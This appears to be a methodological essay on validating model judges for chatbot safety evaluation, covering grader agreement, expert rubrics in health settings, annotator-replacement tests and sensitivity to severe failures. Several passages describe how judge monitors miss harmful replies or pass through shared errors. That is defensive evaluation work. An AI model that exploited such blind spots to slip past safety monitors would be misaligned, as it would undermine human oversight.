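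Taking a vote among several judges can make up for the unreliability of one, to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 13% of harmful replies and their errors are independent, only 0.2% of those replies would be missed by all three. If the judges tend to miss the same replies, the figure could be close to 13%.

The evidence suggests that both situations occur. In the tests of policy wording, judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. A vote among judges should cancel much of that instability.

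*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its four model judges shared errors. On several kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on replies that all the others had got wrong. If the errors had been independent, this would have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. Three of the judges, with overall accuracies from 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of those replies. Mistakes in the human labels could explain part of this drop, because correct judges are marked wrong when the label is wrong. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts, so label errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

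A vote can also hide a disagreement that the evaluator needs to know about. On regulated advice, a majority of the six judges would usually have outvoted Claude Haiku, making the replies look clearly safe. Haiku was applying a stricter rule. Adding a seventh judge wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should give such advice, which is for the people responsible for the policy to decide.

For safety-critical criteria, a single "unsafe" vote is therefore a better trigger for human review than a majority vote. This will send more harmless replies to human graders, particularly if one judge is as strict as Haiku. It can't catch a harm that every judge misses, so people also need to read a random sample of the replies the whole panel passed.

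## Criteria that need expert graders

Readers without specialist training can't recognize some failures. A meal plan for someone with kidney disease may look balanced but contain too much potassium. Advice to cash in a pension may be clear and friendly but leave out the tax bill. Hiring more lay readers doesn't help, because most of them will miss the same problems. A model judge may catch the excess potassium, but the evaluator can't confirm that by comparing its grades with those of lay readers who missed the problem.

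Most of the evidence comes from health. For advice on topics such as credit and hiring, six model judges agreed with one another about safety no better than chance, but no experts graded the same replies.

### Judges that side with lay readers

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of expert, lay and model graders. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay readers per field did the same.

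| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay readers | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%. An evaluator who checked this judge only against lay readers would have seen 80% agreement and concluded that it worked.

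The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, so each is probably based on one verdict for each of the 25 questions. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed the result by one question per field. Across both fields, the judge agreed with lay readers on 40 of 50 questions and with experts on 31. That gap is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the paper's p-value of less than 0.0001 implies.

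The graders' written reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian thought an answer about diabetes should have warned of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations often repeated details from the answers without mentioning such problems. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, but a psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

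Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with lay readers because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. Current models have more medical knowledge than GPT-4, but that would not necessarily stop them from siding with lay readers too.

### Where medical judges do well

Model judges now match experts closely on some medical tasks and poorly on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from 2023 to early 2026. In the 13 studies it compared on correlation, judges' scores correlated with experts' at between 0.40 and 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

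The high results mostly come from narrow tasks with a rubric that describes what earns each grade. The low ones mostly come from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts that the judge had to grade on many qualities. The subject matter doesn't explain the range, since DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a rubric for psychosocial safety, while GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies.

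Raw agreement follows the same pattern. One model judge matched experts on 89% of 13,290 separate statements about patients' hospital stays, while another matched them on 73% of verdicts about counselling. A judge given a patient's records can check whether a statement about the hospital stay appears in them, but whether a counselling reply is appropriate depends on what the grader thinks counselling is for.

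These comparisons are across studies that used different judges, experts and rubrics. Li and colleagues know of no large experiment that varied the judge's design while keeping the medical task the same, so some of the benefit attributed to clear rubrics may come from easier tasks. GPT-4o was the most common judge, so the figures are a weak guide to how well the best current models judge.

The fluency grades showed that a judge can rank texts correctly and still score them too high or too low, so a judge with a high correlation may pass replies that experts would fail. Agreement with at least one expert is also a poor test, because it gets easier with every expert the researchers add. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

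The review also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human graders when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. An evaluator can repeat the edit test from the painkiller example, with an expert planting subtle errors that lay readers would miss.

### How well do experts agree?

Experts often disagree about mental-health replies. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious situations, and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies were desirable, which OpenAI does not report. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if half the replies were desirable, but only 0.19 if 80% were.

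In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found very poor agreement among three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

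Part of the reason may be that the replies didn't differ much. One psychiatrist's average grades on the two harm scales were 4.73 and 4.78, so most replies must have been close to the end of the scale. The intraclass correlation is then low even if the graders give similar grades. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than on ADHD, but their grades for suicidal thoughts were typically only 0.60 points from their average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

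The psychiatrists' dispute about the chatbot's limits reflected different standards, not a statistical effect. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because very few reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. When the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3 that neither would defend.

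Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement using a rubric about the chatbot's behaviour. It covers, for example, whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when needed and whether it gave the user crisis resources. Three clinicians graded each of 90 simulated conversations, with an alpha of 0.77. A model judge using the same rubric reached 0.81 against their consensus.

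This rubric gives graders a set answer to the question the psychiatrists disagreed on: a chatbot that never says it is an AI is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Agreement was also easier for the clinicians because they all worked for Spring Health, which employed most of the researchers, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. When a conversation contained no sign of risk, the form automatically marked four of its five parts "not relevant", so agreeing that there was no risk counted as agreement on all five. Bentley and colleagues planned for this by also calculating alpha without the automatic marks.

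Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for their psychosis study, which tested Gemini, Qwen and Kimi as judges. They reworded the criteria that graders applied inconsistently in a trial, and two graders then reached a kappa of 0.80. Under these criteria, a chatbot should not challenge a delusion or give actionable advice, though other experts might have written a different rubric.

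OpenAI, which worked with more than 170 clinicians, published an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that this is impossible and lists five calming exercises. It would apparently fail both of those criteria. High agreement within a team shows that its graders can apply the rubric, but experts who didn't help write the rubric need to check whether it is right.

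### Physicians as the bar for a judge

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. A model judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether each reply meets each criterion in a rubric. To validate the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 labels from physicians on whether replies met 34 of these criteria. Two to five physicians labeled each case. OpenAI then checked whether the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

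The measure was macro F1. For one kind of verdict, let $TP$ be the number of cases where the judge and the physician both give it, $FP$ the number where only the judge does, and $FN$ the number where only the physician does. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

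*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75%, both among physicians and between the judge and physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model, scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, includes a check on a smaller set, 52 of the English cases. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728.

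Two judges that both meet this bar can still give different results. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade a model that OpenAI had already graded with GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1's on one part of HealthBench but higher on two others, even though the model had spent less effort on its answers. Because the difference changes direction, no single correction can fix it, so *MeditronFO* compares only models graded by the same judge.

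Physicians often miss different dangers, so a second physician can catch what the first overlooked, but a judge that misses a type of drug interaction may miss it in every reply. Its macro F1 could still equal a physician's, so for safety-critical criteria the evaluator also needs to measure the judge's sensitivity to each kind of serious error.

Some tests for accepting a model judge are too easy to pass. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians grade 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's, and a fourth settles disagreements. But the judge passes if the 95% confidence interval for its score includes the physicians' average. Checking the judge on fewer answers widens this interval, which makes a poor judge more likely to pass.

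### Putting expert knowledge into the rubric

If experts write down what a good answer must contain, someone with less knowledge may be able to grade it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, tested this on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The benchmarks covered school essays, answers about biology techniques, AI agents' attempts to order DNA through a company's website interface, and replies to harmful requests. For each biology question, experts had listed 1 to 22 points that a good answer should include.

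The researchers tried five ways of using a model judge:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the experts' whole rubric and gives a grade in one step.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric into more detailed instructions.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each point on the experts' list separately, and a program adds up the results.
- **Split criteria:** a model divides the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program combines the grades using weights.
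- **Automatic tuning:** a program searches for the wording that works best on artificial examples.

Each method's error is its average distance from the expert grade, as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.12 on a ten-point scale is 1.2 points. The single rubric gave the best results overall. It cut the error by up to 9 percentage points on the DNA task and by 21 to 25 on harmful replies, compared with older or smaller judges.

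Dev and colleagues also hired three non-experts for the essays and three for biology. With the single rubric, GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the non-experts on essays, by a cautiously estimated 3 percentage points. On biology, its error was 0.12 and theirs was 0.19, but the cautious estimate of the gap was only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. With three people in each group, the result depends heavily on who they were.

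The difference in cost was much clearer. Each non-expert took about four hours to grade the 48 biology answers and cost $240. GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16, or 1,500 times less. At crowd-worker rates, the judge would still be about 400 times cheaper. These figures leave out the cost of the experts who wrote the rubrics and graded the answers used to check the judge.

This is good evidence for replacing non-experts with a model judge when experts have written the rubric, but it isn't evidence for replacing the experts, because their grades were the standard and the study didn't test how well another expert would have matched those grades. The biology answers also all came from Mistral-7B, a small and dated model, and a stronger model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

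If an adviser writes "mentions the tax due on withdrawal" into a rubric for pension advice, anyone can see whether a reply leaves it out. But a reply can include everything in the rubric and still add a dangerous suggestion that nobody foresaw. Experts therefore need to read some of the highest-scoring replies without the rubric and look for anything it missed.

### One grade or several?

RAND's advice to keep grading simple seems to contradict Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic recommends breaking a broad quality into several dimensions and grading each as pass or fail. In RAND's tests, splitting usually made the judge less accurate. The table shows the average error for two of the five models.

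| Benchmark | How the researchers split the grading | GPT-4.1: single rubric | GPT-4.1: split | Claude 3.5 Haiku: single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Split criteria | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful replies | Split criteria | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

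The conflict is smaller than it looks because the two kinds of splitting have different purposes. In RAND's split-criteria method, a model generated the smaller criteria, and a program set their weights using 85 artificial examples. The aim was to recover one overall grade by combining the scores on those criteria. That can fail because the criteria are wrong, the weights are wrong, or experts don't reach an overall grade by adding up parts.

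Anthropic recommends separate pass-or-fail grades. These are useful even without a total, because an overall grade can hide a dangerous failure, as it did for the painkiller reply. RAND's results give no reason to merge the separate grades.

The sources disagree about whether grading criteria separately improves accuracy. Anthropic suggests that a model may need to grade each dimension separately to grade properly, while RAND's larger models usually did better with the whole rubric at once. RAND's list-of-items test is the closer comparison because experts wrote the items, and its results depended on the model. On biology, checking items one at a time made all three smaller models more accurate and both larger ones less accurate, although most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

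An evaluator should grade dimensions separately if they would lead to different decisions, such as warmth and crisis information, and should not split them further without a reason. The evaluator should decide whether to use one prompt or several by testing both on expert-labelled replies. Until then, separate prompts are the safer default.

RAND's worst results came when software rewrote the rubric. On harmful replies, the rewrite raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. Three other models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that the new prompt made all four models give nearly every reply the same grade. This looks more like a broken prompt than evidence against detailed rubrics, and a quick check against expert labels would have caught it.

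Anthropic also asks researchers to compare the judge with expert labels, report the agreement and read a sample of conversations themselves. It recommends involving clinicians in design and validation, especially for borderline cases. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 1,000 test items for single replies and 100 for complex conversations.

The guidance also requires an evaluation to measure both harmful replies and needless refusals or hedging. The latter are easy to overlook in expert fields, where a refusal looks like the cautious choice. A chatbot that answered every sign of psychosis with one sentence recommending a doctor would pass most of the seven psychosis criteria. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study counted that kind of reply as a failure, because a cold or generic answer can make a person close the chat and not try again. Experts should therefore include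 test cases in which the right answer is to help.

### Using a few expert hours well

Experts should write the rubric first, because every later grade depends on it. The rubric should describe behaviour a grader can point to in the text, list the errors that fail a reply regardless of its other merits, and include borderline examples. Experts should also add missing information to the test questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a HealthBench question lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions will help but won't make experts unanimous.

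Next, they should label borderline replies. Physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies, so a second expert opinion on those adds little. Borderline replies are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputes from features such as length and wording, and did only slightly better than chance. A more practical method is to have two people, or two different judges, grade a larger set, then send the experts the replies where the two grades differ. The experts also need some replies drawn at random, because a judge's accuracy on hard cases is a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary use, and graders who agree may both be wrong.

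Suppose an evaluator has 40 hours of expert time. Two experts could each spend five hours on the rubric and then grade the same 120 replies. Grading would take them 20 hours in total at five minutes per reply, the pace of RAND's biology graders. If they disagree on 22.5% of the replies, the rate in HealthBench, they will have 27 disputes. Discussing each for ten minutes would take nine hours of their combined time, leaving one hour to update the rubric.

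To settle those disputes, the experts should correct mistaken labels, reword unclear parts of the rubric and regrade the replies affected by the new wording. If they disagree about what a chatbot ought to do, as the psychiatrists did about reminding users that they are talking to an AI, more discussion may not help. Whoever is responsible for the product then has to choose a rule, and the report should state that rule and how many replies would have been graded differently under the other one.

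## Testing whether a model judge can replace a human grader

Evaluators often treat the majority vote of several human graders as the right answer and report how often the model judge matches it. That figure can't show whether the judge could replace one of the graders, because individual graders also disagree with the majority. How often they disagree varies by criterion, so a judge that matches the majority on 74% of replies may be as good as a human grader on one criterion and much worse on another.

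Comparing how often the judge and each human grader match the human majority also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each person's own vote counts towards that majority. Suppose three people grade replies as safe or unsafe, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each person then matches the majority on 84% of replies, but an equally accurate judge whose errors are also independent matches it on only 74%.

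### Leaving one person out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) removes this advantage by setting aside one person at a time. If graders A, B and C have graded the same replies, the evaluator first sets A aside and checks, for each reply, whether A's grade or the judge's is closer to the grades from B and C. If A's is closer on 20% of the replies, the judge's is closer on 12%, and the rest are ties, A leads by eight percentage points. The judge wins this round if a statistical test shows that A's true lead is smaller than a margin the evaluator chose beforehand. The evaluator repeats this for B and C, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of the rounds.

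Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against trained graders and 20 against experts. The margin grows with expertise because replacing an expert saves more money. On a safety-critical criterion it should shrink with expertise instead, because a larger margin lets the judge fall further short of the human it replaces. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if the evaluator can justify them, and the harm a mistake could cause is a good reason for a smaller one.

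On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six 2024 models tested passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the 85% agreement figure that made model judging respectable, though the test there used only 120 comparisons. On the SummEval news summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency when the prompt contained no examples.

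Mistral, a small open model, did pass on consistency, although its grades across SummEval correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral was the only model that gave 5s about as often. Counting matches rewards a judge for repeating the most common grade, so Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight.

The test also needs each person to grade at least 30 items. Crowd workers often grade far fewer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared ten pairs of texts each, which was too few for the separate tests to be informative. The paper reports only how often the judge agreed with the other graders at least as well as the left-out person did.

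### AltRA-Test, step by step

Omar and colleagues published AltRA-Test in November 2026 for data of this kind. It needs at least three human grades for each item but no record of who gave them. The procedure is:

1. Draw items at random from the dataset until the sample is as large as the dataset itself. The same item can come up more than once.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human grades at random.
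3. Make a second panel by swapping one of the three grades for the judge's.
4. Calculate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) for both panels and subtract the all-human figure from the mixed one.
5. Add a margin to the difference, to allow for a small loss.
6. Repeat all this several hundred times and sort the results. The judge passes if the result at the 5th percentile is above zero.

The margin is

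$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

Here $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panel, so $1 - R_h$ is its disagreement. The constant $c$ (0.1 by default) is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the evaluator will accept. The panel size is $k$, and $k_c$ is the panel size for which the evaluator set $c$. Both are normally 3.

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall no lower than 0.56. At a human agreement of 0.90, the margin is only 0.01, because the judge has a clear standard to match when people agree that closely. With panels of ten, the margin at 0.60 would be only 0.012, since one judge among ten graders changes the panel's agreement less.

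The limit applies to the whole panel, so the judge itself can agree with people somewhat less than the limit suggests. A mixed panel of two people and the judge has three pairs, two of which include the judge. If the judge uses each grade as often as people do, the panel's alpha is the average of the three pairs' alphas. For that average to be 0.56 when the two people agree at 0.60, the judge must agree with each person at 0.54. The default therefore allows the judge to disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other.

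An average loss within the margin isn't enough, because the average comes from one limited sample of items and another sample could give a different result. If a judge's true loss were exactly at the margin, its average would pass about half the time. Requiring the 5th percentile to be within the margin cuts that risk to about 5%.

On SummEval, for example, human agreement was 0.60, and agreement averaged 0.58 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the panel. That loss of 0.02 was half the margin. But at the 5th percentile, the panel was still 0.02 short of human agreement even with the margin added, so the judge failed. It may be an acceptable replacement, but the test's 300 summaries were too few to show that it is.

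Omar and colleagues checked the procedure with simulated graders, for whom they knew the right answers. With 200 items and four possible grades, judges passed 98% of the time when they made fewer errors than the people, and about 1% of the time when they made more. They also tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works where there is a right answer, but it can't show that the test works for style or humour.

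### Which judges pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every medium, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the best prompt for each pair, it passed in 95 (47%).

Whether a judge passed depended more on what people had graded than on which model was the judge. The table shows results on seven of the text datasets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that passed most often, using its best prompt.

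| What people graded | Human agreement | With Gemini in the panel | Gemini passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness expressed in a text | 0.90 | 0.69 | No |
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.51 | No |
| Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | 0.07 | No |
| Preference between two answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | Yes |
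| Safety of a conversation (DICES) | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |

All 11 text judges passed on star ratings, and none passed on loneliness, hate speech or persuasiveness. Two passed on summary quality and four on DICES. High human agreement didn't guarantee a pass, since people agreed more on loneliness than on anything else in the table.

The three failures differ. On persuasiveness, replacing one person's grades with random ones would have left the panel's agreement at about 0.10, so Gemini predicted these readers' grades no better than chance. On hate speech, Gemini's average loss was within the margin of 0.047, and only the 5th percentile fell short. This kind of failure means the evidence is insufficient, and more items might change the verdict.

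Gemini raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. In those passes, it was closer to the people's shared view than a typical person was.

The higher figure of 95 passes may be inflated, because it comes from trying several prompts on the same items and keeping the best. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) shows how much this selection can matter. It applied Calderon and colleagues' test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine, trying about 56 combinations of model and prompt per criterion. At least one combination passed for 90 of 103 criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations passed. If 56 unfit judges each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be $1 - 0.95^{56}$, or 94%. Judges tested on the same answers aren't independent, so the real risk is lower, but an evaluator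 should still choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

Whether a judge passes also depends on the test used. Omar and colleagues could apply both tests to nine of their datasets, and the results matched in 68 of 94 cases. On DICES, four judges passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. On an irony dataset, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. No one knows the right answers for these datasets, so the comparison can't show which test was correct. A report that a judge "passed" should therefore name the test and the margin.

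### How many items, and how much agreement

About 100 items are often enough to test whether a model judge can replace a human grader. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only around 111 to pass. In the simulations, better judges passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no grades need more items, because chance agreement is high with only two options, so a real difference is harder to detect. Better judges passed 82% of the time on these grades with 200 items. Many safety criteria use yes-or-no grades, so 200 items is a more sensible minimum for them.

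Grading even 100 items would take 25 hours of expert time if three experts each spent five minutes on every item. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting some less qualified graders and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than they do. A pass would justify using the judge instead of those graders, but not instead of the expert.

Human agreement should be at least 0.2, because below that the margin is wide enough for a useless judge to pass. If human agreement is 0.05, replacing one person's grades with random ones lowers it to about 0.02. That loss of 0.03 is within the margin of 0.095, so the random judge passes. If human agreement is 0.2, the same replacement lowers it by about 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08, so the random judge fails. In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed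 in 62 to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05.

On a dataset about the quality of synthetic speech, human agreement was 0.05, and all seven audio judges passed with their best prompts. Those seven passes count towards the 95 in the overall pass rate, but they show only that the judges were no worse than people whose grades were close to random.

If agreement is low because of careless graders or an unclear rubric, the evaluator can fix those and run the test again. If people really hold different views, the evaluator has to decide whose views should count, or keep asking people.

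### Minority views and shared mistakes

A judge can pass because it matches the largest group of graders. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with two groups that had different standards. When one group was much larger, a judge that followed it usually passed despite ignoring the smaller group. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it applied that group's standard more carefully than the human graders did.

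The group-wise variant deals with this by running the test separately on each group's grades. Three of the four judges that passed on DICES as a whole failed with Latinx graders. All their failures were narrow, and with 13 groups some narrow failures are likely. If the results were independent, a judge with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time. A narrow failure is therefore a reason to collect more grades from that group before rejecting the judge. The variant is also costly because it needs at least three grades per item from each group.

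A judge may raise agreement by always giving the most popular view. This is useful if the evaluator wants one grade per reply, but not if the evaluator wants to learn how much readers differ about a chatbot's tone. For the second purpose, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence variant, in which a judge fails if it lowers or raises agreement by more than the margin.

The equivalence variant needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly larger margin ($c$ = 0.125), judges exactly as error-prone as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A judge could also pass without representing anyone's minority view, if it follows the majority but makes random mistakes that produce as much disagreement as there is among people.

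Neither variant can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human graders. A judge that overlooks the same dangers as lay graders will agree with them and pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak graders to make a judge look good. Researchers should therefore report who the graders were and how well they agreed with each other.

### Testing for severe failures

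Both replacement tests average over items, so a few terrible mistakes hardly affect the result. Suppose human graders call 30% of 300 replies unsafe, with an agreement of 0.60. Most of the unsafe replies are only mildly unsafe, but three could kill someone, and all the graders flag those three. A judge that is as good as a person on the other 297 replies but calls those three safe would lower the panel's agreement by only about 0.016, well within the margin of 0.04. A random sample of 100 or 200 replies may not contain a reply that dangerous.

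*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins et al., 2025) argues that a safety case for a model judge should account for the severity of its errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes first checking that a judge's grades don't change with irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers, and then testing the judge on known errors that range from minor to life-threatening. For uses it classes as higher-risk, the framework requires tests of every critical aspect of safety before deployment.

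For a safety-critical criterion, the evaluator should therefore add a second test to measure the judge's sensitivity on a set of severe failures. Qualified people confirm that every reply in the set is seriously unsafe. The judge then grades each reply with the same prompt it will use in practice, and the evaluator counts how many it flags.

Suppose it flags 60 out of 60. That doesn't mean it never misses. If the judge misses a share $m$ of such failures, its chance of catching all $n$ in the set is $(1-m)^n$. With $m$ at 5% and $n$ at 60, that chance is 4.6%, so a perfect score would be unlikely but possible. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is

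$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 4.9% for 60 replies. A quick approximation is 3 divided by $n$.

| Severe failures caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 22% |
| 60 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 59 of 60 | 7.7% |
| 299 of 299 | 1.0% |

These are one-sided limits, because only a high miss rate is a problem. The upper end of a two-sided interval is slightly higher, at 6.0% for 60 of 60. Rates of rare failures found by human graders need confidence intervals too. *PresenceBench* (2026) reports that people found 3 safety failures in 90 cases from one model, a rate of 3.33%, with an exact two-sided interval of 0.69% to 9.43%.

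The evaluator should decide how many misses are tolerable before building the test set. If a chatbot produces 20 severe failures a month, a judge that misses 5% of them lets through about one a month. If that is too many, 60 examples can't show that the judge is good enough. Showing that it misses no more than 1% takes about 300 examples.

The calculation assumes that the examples are separate cases and resemble the failures that will occur in use. Sixty rewordings of six dangerous replies provide little more evidence than the original six. Examples that the evaluator has used to improve the judge's prompt don't count either.

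#### An example from medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, built a test of this kind for AI agents that work with patients' electronic records. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of an agent's work, such as looking up a potassium level and ordering a supplement. From these, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open models judged each faulty copy and its correct version. The table shows their combined results when Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict on whether the agent had done the task correctly and safely.

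| What the judges saw | Most severe errors missed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final answer | 11% | 56% |
| Also its actions | 0% | 44% |
| Also the replies from the records system and the agent's reasoning | 8% | 8% |

The judges in the first row caught most of the severe errors only because they flagged more than half of all records, so their sensitivity is misleading on its own. Many errors left the final answer unchanged, and the judges couldn't tell records with those errors from correct ones. A severe-failure set therefore needs matched safe examples to show whether the judge is responding to the danger or flagging indiscriminately.

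The second row shows no missed severe errors, but its 95% interval of 0 to 0% understates the uncertainty. Ghafouri calculated the intervals by resampling the tasks, and resampling data with no misses always gives zero misses. Only 12 of the 416 errors were in the most severe class, so a judge that caught all 12 could still have a true miss rate as high as 22%. Using six judges doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all saw the same 12 errors. The severity ratings also came from fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

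Combined figures can hide a weak judge or a whole class of missed errors. MedGemma, the only judge with special medical training, was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's original grader, a program that checks answers and orders against fixed rules, accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A grader that missed only those 38 errors would still have an overall sensitivity of 91%.

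## Dividing the work between people and models

A model judge can grade every reply a chatbot writes, while people can grade only a small share. Evaluators usually combine the two in one of four ways, and each leaves different mistakes undetected.

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies a day, of which 50 are harmful. A model judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and passes 98% of the safe ones, so it flags 45 harmful replies and 199 safe ones. The staff can read about 250 replies a day.

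| Arrangement | What the staff read | Harmful replies among them | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge grades everything and people audit | 250 random replies | About 1 | Most of the judge's individual mistakes |
| The judge screens and people decide | The 244 flagged replies | 45 | The 5 harmful replies that the judge passed |
| People grade everything and the judge looks for slips | Every reply in a set of up to 250 | About 1 | Mistakes that the people and the judge share |
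| People alone | 250 random replies | About 1 | The graders' own mistakes, and any harm in the 9,750 unread replies |

Screening is the best way to find harmful replies, but it undercounts them because the staff never see the five that the judge passed. An evaluator who needs an accurate count as well can split the reading time, for example between the 200 most serious flags and 50 random replies that the judge passed.

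### The judge grades everything and people audit

This arrangement suits questions about averages, such as whether a new version of a chatbot is more coherent than the old one. The model judge must already have passed a test on that criterion. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has its own models grade the new model's replies on topics such as self-harm, with human review as an additional check.

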